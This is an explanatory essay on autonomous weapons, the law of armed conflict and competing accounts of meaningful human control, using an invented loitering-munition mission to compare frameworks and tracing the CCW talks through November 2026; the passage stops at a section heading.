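# Human control over autonomous weapons and tools for assessing mission risk before deployment

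## What autonomous weapons are and what mission risk means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further intervention by an operator. This definition follows the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Because nobody approves each strike, people have to exercise most of their control over the weapon earlier, when they design it, test it, and decide where and for how long to use it. Many states and campaigners want a rule requiring this control to be "meaningful", but they disagree on what the word means.

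The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, gives a nearly identical definition in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). According to the paper, a person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radar signals. Its software compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised description of a kind of object, such as one type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who launched the weapon therefore knows what kind of object it should hit, but not which one, or exactly when or where.

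A weapon can fit this description without using artificial intelligence. Examples include landmines, the automatic guns that protect warships from incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that carry a warhead and circle over an area until they find a target to crash into. The US directive excludes mines, so a count of autonomous weapons in service depends partly on whether mines are included. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under the watch of an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees these practices becoming less common as militaries invest in offensive loitering munitions, swarms and AI for targeting.

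A weapon is autonomous if it selects its own targets. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an explainer from the Turkish broadcaster Anews, contrasts this with a remotely operated drone, which may leave every decision about targets and force to a human operator. A drone is not an autonomous weapon just because it steers itself to a place. A missile that homes in on a target an operator has already chosen is not autonomous either; the US Department of Defense calls it semi-autonomous.

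Under the US directive, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its operator selects a particular group of targets instead of a single one, such as a specific formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the operator has selected a type of target and not a particular group. The same munition can therefore count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on what its operator knew at launch.

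Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares such software with autonomous weapons. The software can help throughout the targeting process, from drawing up lists of targets to assessing the damage afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon works only at the attack stage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant strikes unless something stops it, but when the software makes the same mistake, a person still has to believe it and act on it before it causes harm.

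That safeguard depends on the person's readiness to disagree. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a weapon is effectively autonomous if its operator passively approves one recommendation after another. They also cite the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system with two modes. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has detected and selected. In auto-fire mode, the system fires by itself.

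People in the field often describe these differences in terms of a "loop". With a person in the loop, the weapon strikes only targets that the person has chosen. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects targets while someone watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The first two correspond roughly to the American classes "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Supervision depends on communications, so when the radio link fails, a weapon built for a person on the loop operates with people out of the loop.

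### From design to attack

The US process is a convenient example because its rules are public. It starts with the military services, which order the weapon and oversee its design. Engineers and officers decide what the sensors will look for and what limits the weapon will have. Blanchard and Bruun observe that part of the targeting decision moves to this early stage, because people define the general type of target and the weapon selects the specific target during the attack.

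The services then test the weapons. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards for realistic trials and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, including against an enemy who is trying to deceive or jam them. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, says that risk assessment begins in the design phase and grows more specific through simulations, trials, exercises and limited first deployments. The aim, he says, is for developers to know the weapon's operating limits, meaning the conditions within which they can say how it behaves.

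Lawyers examine the weapon during this process. For most new kinds of autonomous weapon, three senior officials must approve the weapon before full development begins, and three must approve it again before it is used in operations. Some uses are exempt, such as supervised defence of a base or ship against incoming missiles.

From here on, people in the field make the decisions. A commander authorises the weapon for a mission and limits its targets, the area it can operate in and how long it can operate. The commander has legal advisers, and under the US directive may use the weapon only in ways consistent with its testing and approval. An operator, whose training the service must have certified, then activates the weapon and supervises it where possible. The weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a profile, with no person making a decision at that moment.

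The weakness of this chain is that engineers know how the sensor behaves but not where it will be used, and commanders have the opposite problem. Tools for assessing mission risk largely try to give commanders the engineers' knowledge in a form they can use on the day of the mission.

### The legal rules and the weapons review

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but Anews reported in November 2026 that its members had agreed only to keep working for two more years. Existing international humanitarian law applies in the meantime, and three of its rules matter most.

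The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, but a civilian lorry meets it only while it is being put to military use, such as carrying soldiers to the front.

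The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule compares what was expected at the time rather than the actual results.

The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians. They must verify their targets, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that civilian harm would be excessive.

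All of this assumes that someone is weighing particular facts, but nobody is doing so when an autonomous weapon strikes. The ICRC addresses this gap by arguing that the attack begins at activation, so whoever activates the weapon must ensure that every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. Taken literally, its demand would also rule out almost any weapon, since every sensor sometimes errs. But elsewhere the ICRC refers to changes that are "reasonably foreseeable" and to civilian vehicles that one could "reasonably" expect to trigger a strike. Someone therefore has to decide how much error it is reasonable to expect, and how much is too much.

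The weapons review happens much earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states parties to determine whether the law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the normal or expected circumstances of use, so in the ICRC's view they must be able to understand and predict what the weapon will do. The state must review the weapon again if a later change, including one made through machine learning, affects how it selects or engages targets. Although the United States is not a party to the protocol, Shanahan says that its lawyers review weapons throughout their life.

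A favourable legal review establishes that a weapon has lawful uses, but not that a particular mission would be lawful. For example, a munition that recognises warships may pass review because it performs well on the open sea, but a commander could still break the law by sending it into a crowded harbour.

### The test mission

The following invented mission gives the different tools the same problem. A brigade wants to destroy the enemy's mobile air-defence launchers. It plans to send ten loitering munitions over an area of 20 by 20 km for three hours. Jamming will cut the radio link. The area holds about 4 launchers and 400 civilian lorries.

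These munitions are autonomous weapons in the full sense, because the brigade knows what type of target it is after but not where the individual launchers are. With the link gone, people are out of the loop, meaning nobody can look at what a munition has found or call it back.

The launchers are the intended targets and raise few legal difficulties, since they are military objectives by nature, the category for which the ICRC considers autonomous weapons least risky. The harder problem is that the munition may mistake lorries for launchers. There is one launcher per 100 square kilometres and one lorry per square kilometre, so a munition that searches the area evenly will encounter about a hundred lorries for each launcher. How many it would mistake for launchers depends on error rates, which the mission description does not give.

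The ICRC contrasts a weapon that searches for the signature of a certain military submarine, which is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, with one that searches for utility trucks used by enemy soldiers, which may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A mobile launcher falls between these examples because it is a military vehicle but is often built on a lorry chassis. On the ICRC's reading, launching the munitions would be an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian lorries to trigger strikes.

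Ten munitions are searching for about four launchers, so several may reach the end of their three hours without finding a target. The US Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to break off or get new input from its operator. These munitions will have no operator to consult, so they must be able to disarm or destroy themselves, and someone must have tested that they do.

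### Likelihood, severity and what remains

Mission risk is the chance and severity of harm or failure when a particular weapon is used on a particular mission. Both matter, because a munition that very occasionally hits a bus may be a much greater risk than one that often lands harmlessly in a field. Military planners commonly combine the two in a matrix. The one below is a simplified illustration, not any army's official scale.

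| Likelihood during the mission | Minor harm | Serious harm | Grave harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High |
| Likely | Medium | High | High |

A definition of risk also has to specify who or what could be harmed. Shanahan describes two assessments that US commanders make before a deployment. "Risk to mission" concerns how much the weapon will help the mission succeed, or how much its absence will compromise the mission, taking the drawbacks into account. "Risk to force" concerns whether using the weapon, or not using it, makes harm to American and allied personnel more likely. Both assessments rightly include the consequences of doing nothing, because if the brigade leaves the launchers alone, they may shoot down the aircraft that its soldiers depend on.

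Neither heading covers civilians, though Shanahan names avoiding civilian casualties among the Pentagon's aims and leaves much of the matter to legal scrutiny. Any assessment of the test mission needs to list risk to civilians separately, because the brigade benefits from the strike while the lorry drivers bear much of the danger, and a single combined score would hide that difference.

If a munition hits a lorry and kills the driver, the harm is grave, so the right-hand column applies. The row is much harder to determine. It has to reflect the likelihood of a mistake over the whole mission, because a mistake that is unlikely with any one lorry may be likely with 400 of them on the roads. A planner who enters the likelihood for a single encounter will read "medium" where the answer should be "high".

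The brigade can reduce the risk to civilians by shrinking the area, shortening the flight, waiting until the roads are emptier, or using a different weapon. Most of these steps also lower the chance of finding a launcher, which raises the risk to the mission. The risk that remains after the safeguards is the residual risk, which someone must accept or refuse. The US Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Shanahan likewise holds that no weapon is free of risk, and values repeated assessments partly because they show who may accept which risks, and at what level of command.

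The law limits which risks a commander may accept, and the matrix does not show this limit. A commander may use ten munitions on a poor chance of finding anything, and may expose soldiers to danger for good reason. But no officer of any rank has the authority to accept the risk if the expected harm to the lorry drivers is excessive or the munitions cannot distinguish a lorry from a launcher.

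## What makes human control meaningful

International humanitarian law limits the harm a commander may risk, but it has no explicit rule on how much control people must keep over a weapon that chooses its own targets. Many states and campaigners want to add a standard of meaningful human control, which would roughly require people to keep enough control over a weapon's use of force to be responsible for it. Some argue that existing law already implies this standard. Accounts of how much control is enough differ, so the same mission can meet the standard under one account but not another.

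### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews. The group wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks. The British government's position was that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 (2015) replied that human control must involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

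Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give an example of control that is not meaningful. A person sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets.

Article 36's original paper set three requirements to exclude cases like this. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects, and the reason for targeting any particular object. A person must start the attack by a positive act. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

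The group had asked for control over individual attacks, but others adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without specifying individual attacks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people could then mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), or over individual attacks.

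In the test mission, the brigade controls its munitions up to launch, since it decides where they fly and for how long. Once they are in the air, nobody controls their critical functions. Whether anyone controls the individual attacks depends on when an attack begins. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) share the ICRC's view that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. They note that a 1982 survey of military lawyers found much the same view of mines. On this reading, the launch is the attack, and the commander decides on it. If an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target, the test mission could involve up to ten attacks that nobody decides on.

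Some campaigners made the absence of meaningful human control part of their definition of the weapon. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". By that definition, nobody could have meaningful control over a fully autonomous weapon, so the dispute becomes which weapons are fully autonomous. The American and ICRC definitions refer only to what the weapon does after activation, so they leave open whether humans can have meaningful control over it.

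### Informed decisions

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, started from weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy. They reasoned that a definition of meaningful human control that outlawed most of these weapons would be unrealistic and would miss whatever is new about autonomy.

Horowitz and Scharre argue mainly against a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns on military robots. In 2014 ICRAC asked that a commander have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate about the target, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that soldiers have lacked full awareness of their targets since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They regard a fighter pilot who fires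 at an aircraft beyond visual range as in control, even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide and only sensor data to go on.

They set out three conditions of their own:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

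The demand for informed decisions is meant to keep people legally accountable and morally responsible. Horowitz and Scharre worry that if a weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target, everyone involved could say they had not chosen that target. They cite the 2003 Iraq War, when American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft and killed the pilots. The condition on design, testing and training addresses a separate worry, that a weapon may be lawful when it works properly but still attack many wrong targets when it fails.

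A weapon that nobody can recall may satisfy these conditions if its operators understand how it behaves and where it goes wrong. The people involved don't each need to understand the whole operation. One officer may choose the target and another may release the weapon, and each is responsible for their own part, provided that neither trusts the other blindly.

The argument from existing practice is incomplete, though, because none of the examples that Horowitz and Scharre discuss resembles the test mission, in which the munitions choose their own targets and nobody is watching. A catapult crew could not see behind the walls, but they chose where to aim. Of the examples, only the defensive systems against missiles, rockets and aircraft select their own targets, and a person watches those systems and can switch them off.

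Horowitz and Scharre also leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or just a way to make sure people can follow the existing ones. If it is a new requirement, a weapon that could comply with every current rule would still be illegal whenever people lacked meaningful control over it.

### Limits on the weapon, the surroundings and the user

Boulanin and colleagues start from the user's uncertainty about what the weapon will strike, when and where. They treat human control as whatever reduces this uncertainty or compensates for it.

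Supporters of human control over autonomous weapons have legal, ethical and practical reasons for wanting it. The law requires judgements about circumstances that may change after launch, and value judgements, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive, which they do not think anyone can reduce to numbers. Ethically, they separate concern about results, chiefly the danger to civilians, from concern about how people decide to kill. Someone with the second concern may object even to a weapon that harms no civilians, because no person has considered the individual it kills or had the chance to show mercy. The practical reason is that militaries want weapons that do what their users intend.

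The study groups the possible measures into three kinds:

- **Controls on the weapon** include a narrow target profile, limits on where and how long it operates, limits on its effects, and a mechanism that disarms or destroys it if it leaves its area.
- **Controls on the surroundings** keep civilians and the weapon apart. A navy can declare an exclusion zone, and an army can put up barriers and warning signs or use the weapon only where there are no civilians.
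- **Controls through human-machine interaction** allow a person to supervise the weapon, veto a strike or switch it off, and include the training needed to do so.

The right combination of controls depends on the mission. If one kind of control is weak, the others have to be stronger, and Boulanin and colleagues expect most missions to need all three. They say the law seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. A weapon aimed at objects might not need it in some narrow circumstances, if the other controls make the user certain enough that protected people and objects are not at risk. They are particularly wary of target profiles that fit vehicles used by both soldiers and civilians, unless the user can reliably keep civilian vehicles out of the area.

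Supervision has its own weaknesses. People lose concentration over long periods, trust machines too readily, and can come to feel that the machine is responsible for the outcome. Boulanin and colleagues therefore care about what the supervisor actually does. They adapt a scale by the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, which runs from the most human deliberation to the least:

1. The user deliberates about a target before every use of force.
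2. The system lists targets and the user chooses among them.
3. The system selects a target and the user must approve the strike.
4. The system selects and strikes, but the user can override or cancel.

The second and third levels count as human control only if users do more than rubber-stamp the system's proposals. Blanchard and Bruun also point to the danger of rubber-stamping. The test mission falls below the lowest level because jamming removes even the user's ability to cancel.

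Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that the level of human control required should vary with the weapon and its use. A sailor cannot deliberate about each of a large number of missiles approaching a ship, and requiring it would leave the crew undefended. But when a weapon is aimed at people, a soldier can surrender or be wounded from one moment to the next and so become unlawful to attack. Boulanin and colleagues think that such a weapon is likely to need a person supervising it, or choosing its targets, in all circumstances. A single level for all weapons would therefore be too strict for missile defence or too lax for weapons aimed at people. If the level varies, however, somebody has to decide which level a new weapon needs, and the military that wants the weapon has an interest in that decision.

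### Time, geography and discernment

In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, supports the standard of meaningful human control but calls it useless, and potentially harmful, until someone spells out what it means in practice. He proposes that lawyers and policymakers assess three factors when they review a weapon.

Time is the longest period that could pass between when people can no longer abort or divert the weapon and when it strikes. Geography is the size and contents of the area where it may strike, so a stretch of desert counts for less than a few city blocks. Discernment is how carefully the weapon discriminates before it strikes. Cook means this to be broader than the legal rule of distinction, because the weapon should ideally take account of a target's surroundings as well as its identity.

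The reviewer weighs the factors together. A weapon that does badly on one or two of them must do well on the rest. The table applies the test to three of Cook's examples and then to the test mission.

| Weapon | Time without control | Geography | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Virtually unlimited | A few feet per mine, but often many mines over a wide area | None |
| AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile | A few minutes | Within about 100 km, high in the air | Pursues the target chosen at launch |
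| ACTUV, a planned unmanned vessel for hunting submarines | Up to 90 days | Potentially huge stretches of ocean | Unknown, but probably narrow |
| Munitions in the test mission | Up to three hours | 400 square km with about 400 civilian lorries | Match a launcher profile, with an unknown error rate |

Cook concludes that the landmine would probably fail unless soldiers laid it well away from civilians and removed it afterwards. The missile does much better, and the submarine hunter falls between the two. He suggests that the submarine hunter would do better if it checked in regularly with an operator, patrolled a smaller area or looked for a narrower range of targets.

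### Two verdicts on the test mission

The test mission probably fails Cook's test as it stands, because three hours is much longer than a missile's flight and the area is full of civilian traffic. The munitions would therefore need very good discernment, and nothing in the mission description suggests they have it. Boulanin and colleagues would also reject the mission, since nobody can supervise the munitions and nobody has kept the lorries away.

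The two accounts lead to different conclusions about a better munition. Suppose it mistakes a lorry for a launcher only once in 100,000 looks. If each of the ten munitions looked at every lorry once, there would be 4,000 looks and, if the errors were independent, about a 4 per cent chance of at least one mistaken strike. Suppose also that the munition counts the people and vehicles around a launcher and holds its fire if the number is above a limit the commander set before launch.

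There is a good case that this munition passes Cook's test. He gives the highest rating for discernment to a drone that looks for one specific high-value target and strikes only if it has identified the target and found that the collateral damage would be within standards set by a human authority before launch. The improved munition works in much the same way, except that it looks for a type of target. Its discernment could therefore make up for the three hours and the busy roads.

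The improvement solves only part of the problem for Boulanin and colleagues. They accept that if the profile covers only things that are military by nature, such as launchers, a user can sometimes reasonably assume that everything fitting it is a lawful target. But a launcher may drive into a village after the munitions take off. Boulanin and colleagues do not think a commander can foresee the effects from the planning assumptions alone when civilians are nearby and circumstances change quickly, and they want someone to supervise the weapon in real time. Jamming makes this impossible, so the brigade would have to keep civilians out of the area or send the munitions somewhere that has none.

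The disagreement is about the limit that the commander set before launch. Cook can treat this limit as the commander's own judgement, which the munition applies later. Boulanin and colleagues hold that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes a person who knows the circumstances, and that a number fixed in advance cannot replace that person. More accurate sensors would not resolve the disagreement. Some experts at the workshop behind their study thought technology might one day overcome such difficulties, but even they expected users to exercise all three kinds of control for now.

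### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have long asked what kind of control makes someone responsible for an action. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see good reason to run into the street and help someone but be unable to do it, so his decision-making does not respond to reasons in the way that responsibility requires. A brainwashed person's decisions may respond to reasons, but those reasons are not the person's own.

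Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people act. They turn the two requirements into conditions they call tracking and tracing, both of which are necessary for meaningful human control.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander does not want to strike when children are present, the system must detect any children who are there, avoid false detections, and hold its fire when it detects them. It must be disposed to do this across a range of situations, including ones that don't arise during the mission, so a weapon that spares the children by luck does not track the commander's reasons.

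As an example of the problem, they describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work perfectly, but most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and the software was detecting the snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A munition trained on pictures of launchers in open fields could similarly mistake a lorry in a field for a launcher, and tests that used similar pictures would not reveal the fault.

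The people whose reasons count may be designers, commanders or legislators, not only operators, and their reasons may be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The attack is unlawful, but in their view it is still under meaningful human control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame.

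Tracing concerns the people who design or use a weapon. It must be possible to trace what the weapon does back to at least one of them, and that person must be in a position to understand what the weapon can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This builds on a familiar idea about responsibility. We blame a drunk driver for the earlier decision to drink, even though the driver may have been incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash.

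Tracing is harder to satisfy than it looks because one person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the engineers know that the munition confuses launchers with lorries carrying long pipes, but assume that the commander is responsible for deciding when to use it. The commander accepts responsibility for the mission but doesn't know about this flaw and overestimates the munition. Everyone has acted in good faith, yet nobody satisfies the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap. They would prevent it before the mission by training commanders properly and designing weapons so that users can check what they are relying on.

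Unlike the philosopher Peter Asaro, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not insist that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Their account of control allows a long delay between the decision and the strike, so the test mission could pass if the munition tracked the right things and the commander really understood it. Their conditions still leave much to judgement. They acknowledge that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that someone has to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably the system must respond to those reasons.

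### Judgement spread over a weapon's life

On another account, human control lies in the whole series of decisions that people make about a weapon. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises three law-journal articles, divides these decisions among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data, the learning methods and how the interface presents information. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what, and they oversee training and maintenance. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if something goes wrong.

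On this account, operators may have the least control of the three, although public debate usually concentrates on them. The weapon may act too fast for them, or they may have watched it for so long that they no longer pay attention. A limit the commander sets beforehand can control the weapon more effectively than a last-minute attempt to intervene. To set such limits, commanders must understand the risks of the weapon they are using, but they don't need to be able to write software, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bullet.

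This describes the test mission quite well. The people who chose the training images and the officer who set the area and the three hours have shaped nearly everything the munitions will do, and the operators can do nothing after launch. It also shows why some human judgement remains when the operator is removed.

The account is less convincing as a standard for how much judgement is enough. Boulanin and colleagues agree that control should extend over the whole chain of command, but they insist that earlier decisions cannot substitute for control at the point of use, because people know the circumstances of the attack only then. The tracing condition presents another difficulty. Just Security's article reasonably says that no single actor bears all the responsibility, but a long chain of people can each make a sensible decision without any of them understanding what the weapon will do on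 the mission. An organisation that spreads its decisions more widely must therefore work harder to ensure that somebody understands this.

### Whether the phrase is too vague

Many people in the field complain that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to apply. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition it might become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Governments could then adopt it, believe they had dealt with autonomous weapons, and go on disagreeing about which ones to allow.

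Cook admits that lawyers could dispute how to score and weigh the factors in his test, that states could exploit its ambiguity, and that violations would be hard to punish. He responds that the law of war already depends on similarly imprecise standards. Military lawyers apply the proportionality rule without a formula for when civilian harm becomes excessive, and courts in many fields weigh several factors at once. He thinks a precise rule could not keep up with new technology or cover every situation.

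Boulanin and colleagues defend the general idea of human control on similar grounds, arguing that a rule about what people must do can outlast a definition of the technology. They think the rival terms, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy, express much the same concern.

The comparison with proportionality answers the complaint about borderline cases well, but it is a weaker answer to the disagreement over what control consists of. Lawyers who argue about proportionality at least agree that they are comparing civilian harm with military advantage. But two lawyers assessing control of the improved munition could agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts, because one accepts a limit set before launch and the other requires a supervisor. Governments could remove much of this uncertainty by stating which controls are compulsory for which weapons, but they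 have not yet agreed to do so. Delegations to the CCW talks were still sharply divided at a session in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The following month, the chair wrote of a need for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports.

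## The UN talks on a rule of human control

In September 2026 the states in the CCW talks agreed on non-binding wording about human control. In November they gave themselves until 2028 to develop it into an instrument and to recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

The CCW is a 1980 treaty against conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, and many states want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop the others from negotiating a protocol within the CCW, even though the protocol would bind only the states that accept it.

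The talks began in 2014, and two years later the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the group's history. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles and moved towards a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. TRANSCEND's *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* calls these discussions highly abstract. States repeatedly affirmed that existing law applies and that human control depends on the context, but did not work out what either means in a particular operation.

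From 2024 the group worked on a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The group's task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else.

### The text agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock so that the adoption would still count as 4 September. The agreed definition classifies a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapon system by what it can do. Before the adoption, In den Bosch explained that a weapon's main function and the purpose of its design are irrelevant, according to a United Nations transcript. As under the US directive, a weapon may fall outside the definition if the people planning the attack have picked out a specific group of targets, but not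 if they have only named a class of targets. The definition therefore covers the munitions in the test mission.

The main requirement is for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control". In its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked delegates to attach "human" to both nouns. Greece preferred the older order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

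States already read the requirement differently. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy told a preparatory meeting the following week that the control may be direct or indirect. Before the adoption, Türkiye had stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On these readings, limits that the brigade sets before launch could count as control. The text therefore does not settle whether such limits can replace a supervisor.

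The draft at the start of the session was more specific than the adopted version. It called for a responsible chain of command and for limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements. It also required that only a human could change the targets and the mission's parameters, and that people could deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply judgement and control, and France listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters among the points still missing.

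The July draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. The adopted text also restricts weapons that cannot comply with that law. These provisions mostly restate existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Türkiye insisted that the word "must" in the text only reflects obligations each state already has, including in the paragraph on legal reviews. This matters because Türkiye, like the United States, is not a party to the protocol that makes weapons reviews compulsory.

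Delegates weakened the provisions on testing the most. The July draft called for trials in realistic and varied operating environments and for weapons that are adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described these requirements as essential to making human control meaningful. But the United States, Russia and some other states insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Delegates also cut the references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons.

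In den Bosch said that the text still contains a broad range of measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This requirement is the closest the agreed elements come to a duty to assess mission risk, but they include little detail on what evidence would meet it. A government can therefore endorse the elements without committing to test a munition against civilian lorries under jamming, for example. France wanted further work on the technical features of tests and on legal reviews of modified weapons, and the United States agreed that the group needed more time to decide when and how to review modifications.

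### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had been growing. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 states).

In October 2026 the question also came before the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and decides by majority vote. A resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument won the support of 163 states, according to Anews's *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 156 votes for the previous year's resolution. Such resolutions do not bind states, and a vote to negotiate "an instrument" is not necessarily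 a vote for a treaty. At the Review Conference, a month after the 2026 vote, Stop Killer Robots counted just over 95 countries in favour of a treaty.

That conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a legally binding agreement. The ICRC and the UN secretary-general wanted binding rules quickly. The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and diplomats told InfoCom (*ΟΗΕ*, 2026) that Russia's procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled.

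The parties reached a compromise at about half past four on the Saturday morning. It gives the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

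The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. But the experts can recommend a protocol in 2028 only if no member government blocks the recommendation, and the governments that resisted the word "negotiate" will still be members. Switzerland has suggested combining binding and political commitments, which might give both sides some of what they want.

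States that want a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots identified the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, as a possible forum. South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the work between forums, and South Korea stressed the need to keep the major states in the process. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out of it.

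### The case for prohibiting weapons that target people

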